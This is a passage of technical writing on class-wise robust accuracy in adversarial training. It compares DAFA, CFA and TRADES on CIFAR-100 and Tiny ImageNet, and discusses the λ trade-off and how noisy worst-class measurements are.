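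Increasing λ in DAFA improves worst-class accuracy only up to a point. Raising λ from 1 to 1.5 increased worst-class accuracy from 30.5% to 32.0% but lowered average accuracy from 49.1% to 48.4%. At λ = 2, worst-class accuracy fell to 29.3% and average accuracy to 47.4%. Taking too much weight from the weakest class's neighbours can make one of them the new weakest class.

The benefit on CIFAR-100 is much less certain. Each class has 100 test images, so one percentage point is one image, and DAFA leads TRADES by only one point, which is about TRADES's standard deviation of 0.94. Worst-class accuracy is also the minimum of 100 noisy class accuracies. On CFA's schedule with ordinary averaging, CFA's ε and β lowered worst-class accuracy from 1.73% to 1.53%. DAFA raised it to 2.20% but lowered average robust accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and all of these networks still have almost no robustness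 on at least one class.

Averaging over several weak classes gives a steadier measure. Wei and colleagues tested CFA on Tiny ImageNet with attacks at 4/255, against a baseline that included weight averaging. CFA raised AutoAttack accuracy on the worst fifth of the classes from 4.2% to 5.2% for standard training and from 4.1% to 5.5% for TRADES. It also raised average robust accuracy by 0.6 and 0.7 points, respectively.
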